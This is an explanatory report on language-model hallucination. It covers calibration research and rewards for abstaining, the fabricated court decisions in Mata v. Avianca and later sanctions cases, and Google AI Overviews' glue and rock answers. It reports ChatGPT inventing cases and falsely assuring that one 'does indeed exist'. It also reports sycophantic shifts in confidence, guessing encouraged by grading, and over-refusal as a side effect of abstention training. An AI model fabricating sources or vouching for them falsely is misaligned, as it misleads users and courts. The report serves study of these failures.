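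By September 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still argued that post-training degrades calibration because hardly anybody measures it. It attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, citing an experiment in which models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own earlier output than in the same answer supplied by the user. For its central claim about instruction tuning and RLHF, however, it cites OpenAI, apparently the GPT-4 report again. Outsiders can test small open models before and after each training stage, but companies seldom publish the versions of their leading commercial models from before post-training, so there is little public evidence about those models.

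Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a model that makes fewer false statements after post-training can still be less well calibrated, which makes it harder to tell which of its remaining statements are doubtful.

### Whether new marking would be enough

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal by giving the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this method reduced the errors of all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it.

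They then repeated the test with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, stating the marking scheme in each question, which they call an "open rubric". The double-checking method now beat the plain model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero there is no reason to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. This supports their main claim that different marking would give developers a reason to adopt methods that already exist.

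The results for the plain models are less encouraging. They abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

Jackson and colleagues found something similar with AA-Omniscience, which takes off a point for every wrong answer. They told each model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Even so, one model attempted 42% of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65%. A program that always abstained would have ranked fourth if added to the 36 models tested. That is a poor result for the models, but it also shows a weakness in the scoring, which ranks a program of little use to anyone above most of them.

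Penalties can work well only if a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Yona and colleagues imagined a model with 60% confidence in every answer. With t = 0.75, that model should abstain on every question, which would raise its score from −0.6 per question to 0 but also withhold all its correct answers. Kalai and colleagues are more optimistic about models' ability to make this distinction. They argue that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than knowing the facts. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply abstain on questions in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must estimate how reliable its answers are. This example also suggests that the task may be harder for a model with partial knowledge of nearly every subject.

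If the people who compare responses for RLHF tend to prefer a complete answer to an admission of ignorance, training will push the assistant towards guessing, regardless of what the benchmarks reward. Altman's remark about "magic" suggests that he thought users shared this preference.

Kalai and colleagues did not test this, but one of the ten benchmarks they surveyed, WildBench, offers a hint. It uses requests from real users, and a language model grades the responses from 1 to 10 for quality. Under its grading guidelines, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" response that contains hallucinations. Because the grader is a model, this is only weak evidence about what people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites somewhat more direct evidence that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs, which is known as sycophancy.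 But if human preferences were the main cause of overconfidence, RLHF would probably harm calibration more than the 2023 comparison of training stages found. Preferences are probably a second pressure towards guessing, which new benchmarks would not remove, but nobody in this debate has yet shown how large it is.

Users also don't say how confident an assistant should be before it answers. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the harm an error does depends on the situation, and a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. A test with an open rubric solves this by stating the penalty for a wrong answer. In ordinary use, the assistant has to infer from the question how much a mistake would matter.

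### Training that rewards abstention

Researchers have also changed the training reward, usually from two levels to three, so that "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. *TIAR* reports that Wei and colleagues (2025) reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% with such a reward. It also describes a 2026 method in which the user specifies a level of risk, t, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a guess at confidence c earns 2c − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when c is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for benchmarks.

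*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to search agents, which look things up before they answer. Its method first estimates the probability p that the model will get each training question right. The model then earns 1 − p for declining and p on average for attempting an answer. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.4 for declining and an average of 0.6 for attempting, so it learns to answer. With a 20% chance, it learns to decline. The reward for declining falls when the model declines too often across a batch of questions.

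That last adjustment addresses the main side effect. *KARL* (2026) reports that methods which explicitly reward abstention reduce hallucinations but also make models refuse questions they could have answered and lower their overall accuracy. How much accuracy falls seems to depend on the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found in tests on several models and datasets that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

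Too strong an incentive to say "I don't know" can make training fail altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this problem for training that penalises errors. For example, a common form of reinforcement learning has the model answer the same question several times, then reinforces the attempts that received higher rewards than the others. If every attempt is "I don't know", they all receive the same reward, and the model gets no signal to try answering again.

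## Invented court decisions, from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

In early 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported an unusual legal argument. There may have been none, in which case ChatGPT should have said it didn't know of any. Instead it invented several, and the lawyer's firm cited them in federal court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the case, Mata v. Avianca, the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief.

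American lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, which the other side and the judge can look up. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" gives the volume, series and first page where the decision is printed. An invented decision is therefore much easier to expose than an invented birthday or profit margin.

### From the filing to the admission

Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounted the case in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

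Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about 30 years of experience, but in state courts. His firm's subscription to Fastcase, a legal research service, gave only limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the statute of limitations. It did so in general terms, without naming any cases. He then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz had worded each of these requests as if such cases existed.

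The firm filed the result on 1 March. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. The court then ran its own search, which also failed. On 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He obtained more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.

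On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions. The invented ones were all excerpts. According to the affidavit, an unnamed "online database" might not have made the full opinions available. The affidavit also admitted that Schwartz and LoDuca could not find the ninth decision, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which one of the invented opinions cited.

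On 4 May the court ordered LoDuca to explain why it should not punish him. Schwartz admitted on 25 May, twelve weeks after the original filing, that the cases had come from ChatGPT. The lawyers eventually accepted that six of the opinions did not exist.

### What an invented opinion looked like

Castel examined one of the six, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, in detail. The invented opinion was presented as a 2019 ruling by the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. It discussed the right treaty and cited the right section of the bankruptcy code. Several other details were real but came from different cases.

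| Detail in the Varghese opinion | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| Citation 925 F.3d 1339 | The pages belong to J.D. v. Azar, a decision of another court |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The number belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All three are real, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |
| The person suing | Susan Varghese sues over a death, then Anish Varghese sues because an overbooked flight left without him |
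| The plaintiff's bankruptcy | It begins under Chapter 7 of the code and is later under Chapter 13, with no explanation |
| A quotation from Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines (2008) | The real case of that name dates from 1996 and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay |

A language model can learn from thousands of opinions what a docket number looks like and where it goes, but which number belongs to which case is arbitrary. ChatGPT had generated a plausible name, citation, docket number and set of judges for each opinion, but in a real opinion these all lead to the same document. Looking up the citation to see which case it belongs to is therefore a very good test, and Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could do it.

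The story was another giveaway, which a reader could spot without a database. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and the opinion broke off without a conclusion. Another invented opinion, Petersen v. Iran Air, cited itself as a precedent and confused the District of Columbia with Washington State. A third, Miller v. United Airlines, applied a treaty on international flights to a real crash on a domestic route from Denver to Colorado Springs. Anyone who read these opinions with some care would have been suspicious, but LoDuca didn't read them, and Schwartz had reason by then not to look closely.

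### Why the model's own assurance is not a check

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law.

He gave the court two accounts of this exchange, and Castel held the contradiction against him. His affidavit of 25 May suggested that he had asked before submitting the cases and that ChatGPT had misled him. On 6 June he said that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer would be false.

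Whenever Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases, its answer was almost no evidence that they were real. A second opinion is useful if it would probably differ when the first one is wrong, but the same model answered both times without looking anything up. Its earlier answers, with their convincing names and numbers, were presumably also part of its input, and a model trained to continue text plausibly tends to stay consistent with that input.

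Suppose that a model says "yes, it's real" about 95% of real cases and 90% of the cases it has invented. A lawyer who starts out thinking that the chances are even should put the probability at 51% after hearing "yes". Now suppose that a search of a legal database finds 99% of real cases and wrongly appears to find 1% of invented ones. After a match, the probability is 99%. (These numbers are made up, but the gap between the two checks is realistic.)

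Asking again can help if the model has to answer afresh, because a guess often changes between attempts. Kalai and colleagues tested a double-checking method that works this way. Schwartz could have requested the same citation in several new conversations and compared the results, but even matching answers would not have confirmed that the case existed, since a model can repeat an error consistently.

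A model with access to legal databases can do a more genuine check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some faulty case summaries written by language models, and tested how well five models found the errors. With search tools and a step-by-step procedure for verifying each citation, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them, a recall 26.2% higher than without these aids. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same citations, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have to check each warning.

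### The finding of bad faith

A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have some basis in the law. A court can penalize unreasonable conduct if the other side asks for a penalty. Here the court raised the possibility of a penalty itself, so Castel had to find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that poor and sloppy research would not have met this standard.

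The lawyers' conduct after they had reason to doubt the cases met that standard. Schwartz had searched for Varghese and failed to find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and added, "I just never thought it could be made up." It is unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but he concealed the result either way. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of documents he had asked no questions about, and had lied about his vacation. Castel called this "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it.

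Schwartz did search a database for at least one of the cases and correctly found nothing, but he explained the result away because he thought of ChatGPT as a search engine. If a search engine returns a document, the document exists somewhere, so failing to find it in a database suggests that the database is incomplete.

On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had attached to an invented opinion. The rule required him to choose the mildest penalty that would deter a repeat, and he considered the lawyers' embarrassment, their clean records and the fact that they had gained nothing. He wrote that the case would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca's reply.

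### Later penalties

Some later courts imposed much harsher sanctions. The largest monetary sanction in an American case involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, according to a review by Vaquill, which sells legal data. Vaquill also summarises several of the rulings below. The details of Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue come from National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

| Ruling | What the lawyer did after the error | Consequence |
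|---|---|---|
| People v. Crabill (Colorado, November 2023) | Did not alert the court, and blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported | $110,204.38 |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue (federal court in New York, February and October 2026) | Filed more false citations while the court was investigating the first ones | Client lost the case; $38,877.59 in fees and costs |
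| Fletcher v. Experian (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche (Ninth Circuit, June 2026) | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension |

Flycatcher had the worst outcome for the client of any of these cases. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the lawyer's main brief did not exist. When Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a brief he proposed to file after that. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits.

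Like Schwartz, the lawyer relied on AI to check his work. By his own account, he found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review, Failla wrote that she did not object to lawyers using AI for research, and that he would have broken Rule 11 merely by submitting cases he had not read.

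English judges reacted similarly. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two cases together in Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor had cited did not exist. The judges referred lawyers from both cases to their professional regulators and warned that anyone who cited nonexistent authorities could face contempt proceedings.

The maximum penalty has risen by a factor of about 22, but the typical lawyer whom a court catches still pays less than Schwartz's firm did in Mata. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the largest public list of such cases. Only 158 had a dollar amount above $1, and the median of those was $3,000. Many others ended in a warning.

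### Counting the cases

*AI Hallucination Cases* is an online database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The people at fault are usually lawyers or "pro se" litigants, who represent themselves, and occasionally expert witnesses or judges.

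The database has grown quickly. Willison (2025) found 116 cases in it on 25 May 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gave 690 in mid-December. Charlotin's page showed 1,522 at the end of May 2026, and Vaquill reported 2,184 from the same page in October. Vaquill's figure is secondhand, but Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, also refers to a public database of more than 2,000 decisions.

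| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Additions to Charlotin's database stayed at about five a day in 2026, so "exploding" no longer describes the total well, although it was reasonable to say in December 2025 that the cases were speeding up. The steady rate doesn't prove that the number of incidents has levelled off, because it also depends on how fast Charlotin and his contributors can find and enter decisions, including old ones.

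Vaquill also sorted the American entries involving lawyers by year of decision, and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The 2025 number was about 15 times that for 2024. At the pace so far, 2026 would end with about 470, a little more than twice the 2025 number. Other readings of the database are broadly consistent with Vaquill's count. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 114 such cases in October 2025, and the Fifth Circuit gave a figure of 239 in its Fletcher ruling the following February.

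Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, identified the lawyers in her 114 cases. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Schwartz fits this pattern closely. He worked at a small firm with a limited research subscription and represented an injured plaintiff.

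Judging risk from the 90% figure for small practices requires knowing their share of all court filings. Pfefferkorn herself describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these practices would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. They may well be at greater risk, since they have fewer colleagues to check a brief and less money for databases.

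The same problem affects the list of tools. Courts identified the tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI products in six, and Anthropic's Claude in five. ChatGPT's lead probably reflects how many people use it. Two of Charlotin's entries from May 2026 name Fastcase, the legal research service whose limits had led Schwartz to use ChatGPT.

### What the number of cases depends on

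It is tempting to read the rising total as evidence that AI models fabricate as much as ever, or more. Liu and colleagues come close to this when they plot the growing number of filings beside the error rates of successive models. But a case enters the database only after several things have happened, and the count is roughly a product of four factors:

recorded incidents = A × f × u × d

where

- A is the number of court filings that people draft with AI;
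- f is the share of those drafts in which the model has fabricated something;
- u is the share of the faulty drafts that go to court without anybody removing the fabrication;
- d is the share of the resulting filings that a court notices and discusses, and that Charlotin then records.

Only f is about the model. The count can rise while f falls, provided that the other factors grow faster.

Nobody knows how much AI is used to draft court filings, though its use has certainly grown. The best evidence concerns people without lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. He then checked complaints from two types of case where the increase was large for signs of AI drafting. After subtracting the share his method would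 have flagged before such tools existed, he classed 13.9% of the complaints that did not use a standard form as consistent with AI drafting. Complaints are a poor stand-in for briefs, which cite far more case law, and there is no similar estimate for lawyers.

The evidence on f is better because researchers can measure it directly. Liu and colleagues gave eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT, the same 92 drafting tasks, which resembled filings that had got people into trouble. The researchers looked up all of the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name didn't match its place in the reports, as with Varghese. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

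Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 1.23% to 6.57%, which is too large to be due to chance. The rise is good evidence that progress was not steady, but it looks larger because they measure it from the lowest of several rates. The rate still fell by about three-quarters over the whole period.

A single fabricated citation is enough to get a filing into the database, so the rate per citation understates the risk. The eight models averaged about 11 citations per document, and newer models produced more. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one hallucinated case 94% of the time at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at the best GPT-4o rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower all three figures. The error rate per citation can therefore fall by three quarters while the share of faulty briefs only halves.

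American entries involving lawyers grew roughly 50-fold between 2023 and 2025. If f fell by half in that time, the other three factors must together have grown about 100-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew at the same rate, u and d would together account for the remaining factor of about 12.

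These estimates are rough. The 50-fold growth rests on only four cases in 2023, and two more would have reduced it to 35-fold. Few lawyers had tried AI in 2023, so they may have adopted it much faster than the general public afterward. The calculation does show that we can't tell from the case count whether models improved, because the known fall in f is small compared with the growth in everything else.

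Little is known about how often people file AI-generated citations without checking them. After Mata, many people expected lawyers to start checking. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recalled that he had "naively assumed" the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. The share of lawyers who check may have risen, but the mix of people filing has also changed. Pro se litigants make up about 60% of American entries, and Liu and colleagues note that they often have no access to commercial databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. Newer models also make checking harder because they cite more obscure cases, and a lawyer is less likely to notice from memory that something is wrong with one. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. People may also check less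 because the models are usually right, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The last factor, d, has probably grown a great deal. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and free tools and contributors help Charlotin find the decisions. His database is also newer than many of its entries. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that he had started it a year earlier, so he had to reconstruct the cases from 2023 and 2024 afterwards. (Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* dates the start to April 2023, but that is the month of the earliest decisions in it.)

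eDiscovery Today considered better detection as an explanation for the growth and objected that, in that case, people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair objection to the idea that Charlotin had simply overlooked old decisions. It has no force against the idea that courts had overlooked old fabrications. If a judge in 2023 did not notice that a case was invented, no decision discusses it, and there is nothing for Charlotin to find. Hardly anybody goes back to check the citations in closed cases.

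Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of briefs from each year and looking up every citation, whether or not a court had complained. This would measure how many fabrications reach the courts without depending on d. Briefs from before 2022 would provide a useful baseline, since false citations are older than chatbots. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009, and their checking system found several citation errors in briefs from before language models came into use.

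### From invented cases to false quotations

If newer models invent fewer cases, a growing share of the remaining errors might involve real cases. A brief can cite a real decision but include a made-up quotation from it or misstate what the judge concluded. These errors are harder to catch because the cited case exists.

The filings in Mata also misrepresented real decisions. The invented Varghese opinion gave a correct citation for El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, a real Supreme Court decision, but attributed to it a passage that it does not contain. Judge Castel found that almost none of the real decisions in the March filing supported the points the lawyers cited them for. In his entry for Mata, Charlotin records ten pieces of fabricated case law, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation.

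So far, the database shows no clear shift away from fabricated citations. Social Science Space (2026) found that they were still the most frequent type of error up to mid-December 2025. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations. These totals combine several years, so they can't show a trend by themselves.

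The newest entries look much the same. Of the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's page at the end of May 2026, 48 have a type of error recorded. Of those 48, 42 involve something invented, and in 37 it was a court decision. False quotations appear in 14, nine of which also involve something invented. The five earliest entries, from April to June 2023, all involve something invented, but the difference is far too small to count as a change.

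Some fabrications do not concern the law. One of the May 2026 entries is for fabricated exhibits or submissions, and The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* covers a lawyer whose brief contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT. Lawyers can also be penalized for false quotations, even when no case is invented. In Miller v. Regions Bank, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations.

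A real shift could still be under way without appearing in these figures. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for its citation, but finding a false quotation requires checking the text of the decision, and finding a misrepresentation requires understanding it. Courts therefore probably miss far more false quotations and misrepresentations than invented cases. The test by Liu and colleagues also misses these errors, since it counts a citation as correct if the case exists under the right name, whatever the brief claims the case decided.

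## Google's glue-on-pizza answer and errors that come from web search

Less than two weeks after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, the feature was recommending glue as a pizza ingredient and rocks as part of a healthy diet. Overviews draw on web search results, so they should be less prone to fabrication than ChatGPT was when it invented the court decisions in Mata v. Avianca without looking anything up.

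### How AI Overviews works

Google first decides whether to show an AI Overview for a query. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), it shows one when it expects a generated answer to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the answer's quality. Google does not publish the exact criteria. Its search systems then pick out relevant web pages, and a customised version of its Gemini model writes a short answer from them, with links.

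Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 AI Overviews, which had a median of eight links. Queries phrased as questions produced an Overview 65% of the time, and other queries less than 10% of the time.

Google's statement that the feature shows only information "backed up by top web results" describes its sources loosely. In the sample collected by Xu and colleagues, about 30% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

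This design can go wrong at several points. Google can show an Overview for a question that no good page answers. Its search systems can pick a bad page when good ones exist. The model can also misread a good page, or add something that none of the pages contains.

### Glue and rocks

The Overview gave the glue answer in response to the query "cheese not sticking to pizza". As quoted in Futurism's *In Deep Dish*, it suggested mixing cheese into the sauce and then stirring in "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier.

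People on social media traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith. Fucksmith wrote that the glue would "add a little unique flavor" and recommended Elmer's school glue, according to the Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. The top comment in the same thread, reproduced on downes.ca, gave a better answer, "Too much sauce, bro." Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year for its content, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*.

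Google gave the rocks answer in response to the query "how many rocks should i eat", and Gruber (2024) copied it in full. According to the answer, geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day for minerals and vitamins that help digestion. The advice came from a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had republished part of the article because the photograph showed one of its advisers. The excerpt in ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and ends with people going to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

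Google's answer follows that text closely at first. It then adds that some people advise against eating pebbles regularly, because they can get stuck in the large intestine. This caution isn't on ResFrac's page, so the model presumably took it from another page or from its training. The model therefore had information that eating rocks is dangerous, but presented it as one of two opinions.

Overviews also repeated other jokes as fact. When asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, Google answered "black". The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced this answer to an Onion joke from 2005.

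Google blamed the rocks answer partly on a "data void", a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018 for search queries, especially obscure ones, that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates the idea by comparing "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for. Golebiewski and boyd mainly worried that manipulators could fill such gaps with whatever they wanted people to see. But nobody seems to have planned the rocks answer. Serious writers don't discuss how many rocks to eat, so a joke was one of the only pages on the subject.

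An ordinary search would probably have listed ResFrac's page too. But a reader who clicked on it would have seen the link to The Onion and the advice about ice cream, and an Overview leaves out those clues.

The glue answer had a different cause from the rocks answer. Cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem, and the forum thread Google found contained sensible advice. Google could have avoided the rocks answer by showing no Overview, but to avoid the glue answer it needed to choose a better comment from that thread.

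### Google's explanation

Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president for search, gave the company's account in a blog post at the end of May. She acknowledged that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up" and that Google needed to get better at handling nonsensical queries and satire. She wrote that forums are often a good source of first-hand information but can also lead to unhelpful advice, such as putting glue on pizza. She said the system had misread web pages in a small number of other cases.

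Reid also defended the feature, writing that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars. She said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. She also said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page, but gave no figure for either.

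Reid did give a figure for policy violations, saying Google had found one on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" for which an Overview appeared. By policy violations she meant content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise unacceptable. The figure is not an error rate, because an Overview can get a date or a price wrong without violating any policy. It also covers only the violations Google found, and Reid did not say whether the glue answer was one of them.

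Google made more than a dozen changes, of which Reid described four:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, and less use of satire and humour;
- less use of forum posts and other user-generated content where it could mislead;
- no Overviews for some queries where they had not proved helpful;
- further restrictions on when Overviews appear for health queries.

All of these affect when an Overview appears or which pages it draws on, but none, as she described them, would help the model recognise a joke on a page it used.

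The restriction on user-generated content may have lasted. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the links in Overviews led to sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 50% of the links in the ordinary results beside them. Less than 1% of the links in Overviews led to Reddit. There is no matching count from May 2024, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the changes Reid described.

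The rocks answer has also lasted, as a reason for distrust. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, researchers watched people look up health questions, and one participant scrolled past the Overview because Google's AI had once told people to eat "three rocks per day". (The answer had recommended at least one.)

### The glue answer returns

In June 2024 a developer, Colin McMillen, noticed that Google was recommending glue again, this time in response to the query "how much glue to add to pizza". The Verge got the same result. According to 9to5Google, the Overview drew on news articles about Google's original mistake, and *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that one of them was from Business Insider. Neither 9to5Google nor Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune could reproduce the answer, so Google had probably already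 blocked it.

Roytburg compared this to "Google bombing", a prank of the 2000s in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became Google's top result for the phrase. The journalists had no such intention. Before May 2024, the web presumably had very little about how much glue to put on a pizza. Afterwards, many reputable articles covered the subject, and most would have repeated the figure of an eighth of a cup.

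The June answer was therefore a different failure from the one in May. The Overview's source was a news article that quoted the glue advice as an example of bad advice. By presenting it as a recommendation, the Overview got the article's meaning wrong, even if it copied the amount correctly. Limiting satire and forum posts would not have prevented this, because the source was neither. The query made the problem worse by assuming that some amount of glue was right.

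Google also seemed to be showing Overviews less often, though the evidence is unclear. Roytburg reported research by BrightEdge, a marketing company, that Overviews had fallen from 84% of searches to 15%, and wrote that Google had "quietly" reduced them after the bad publicity. Google disputed the data, saying that BrightEdge had used a narrow, unrepresentative set of queries and had included people who had opted out of the feature.

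The 84% figure also predates the scandal. It comes from the feature's earlier trial as the Search Generative Experience, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024). Much of the fall may therefore be due to the move from a trial to a public launch.

BrightEdge's later figures are hard to reconcile with the 15%. MediaPost's *Google AI Overviews Drop In Search, OpenAI ChatGPT Hides Referral Traffic* reported that the share of queries with AI Overviews fell from 11% to 7% during June 2024. A year after the launch, BrightEdge's *One Year Into Google AI Overviews* put the share at just over 11% and called this a 22% increase since the feature's debut, which implies a starting point of about 9%. The June fall is consistent with Google becoming more cautious, but the drop from 84% to 15% is poor evidence of that.

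### Whether the glue answer was a hallucination

The Daily Dot thought the glue answer was not "a complete hallucination", since a person had written the advice. Reid claimed more broadly in her post that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" or make things up as other AI products might. She wrote that when they are wrong, they have usually misread a query or a page, or there is little good information available.

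The glue answer was still a hallucination, because the Overview recommended a false remedy for loose cheese without any sign of doubt. Reid's claim holds only if "hallucinate" means to invent, since the model repeated advice that already existed.

The answer was also faithful to the literal wording of its source. A faithfulness test checks whether the source text supports each claim in an answer. The glue answer would have passed, because Fucksmith's comment fully supports the claim that an eighth of a cup of glue makes the sauce tackier.

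If ResFrac's page was the only source for the rocks answer, the advice to eat a rock every day would have passed the test, and the warning about the large intestine, the one sensible part, would have failed.

An error rate for a system with retrieval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers checked its answers against the sources it retrieved or against the facts.

### Legal research tools

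Companies that sell legal research tools made some of the boldest claims about retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools and compared them with GPT-4 answering without retrieval.

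The researchers put together 202 legal queries and registered them in advance so they could not select only those the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 questions whose answers depended on the place or date, 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false assumption. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and counted one as hallucinated if it said anything false or cited a source that did not support it. The glue answer would have counted under this definition.

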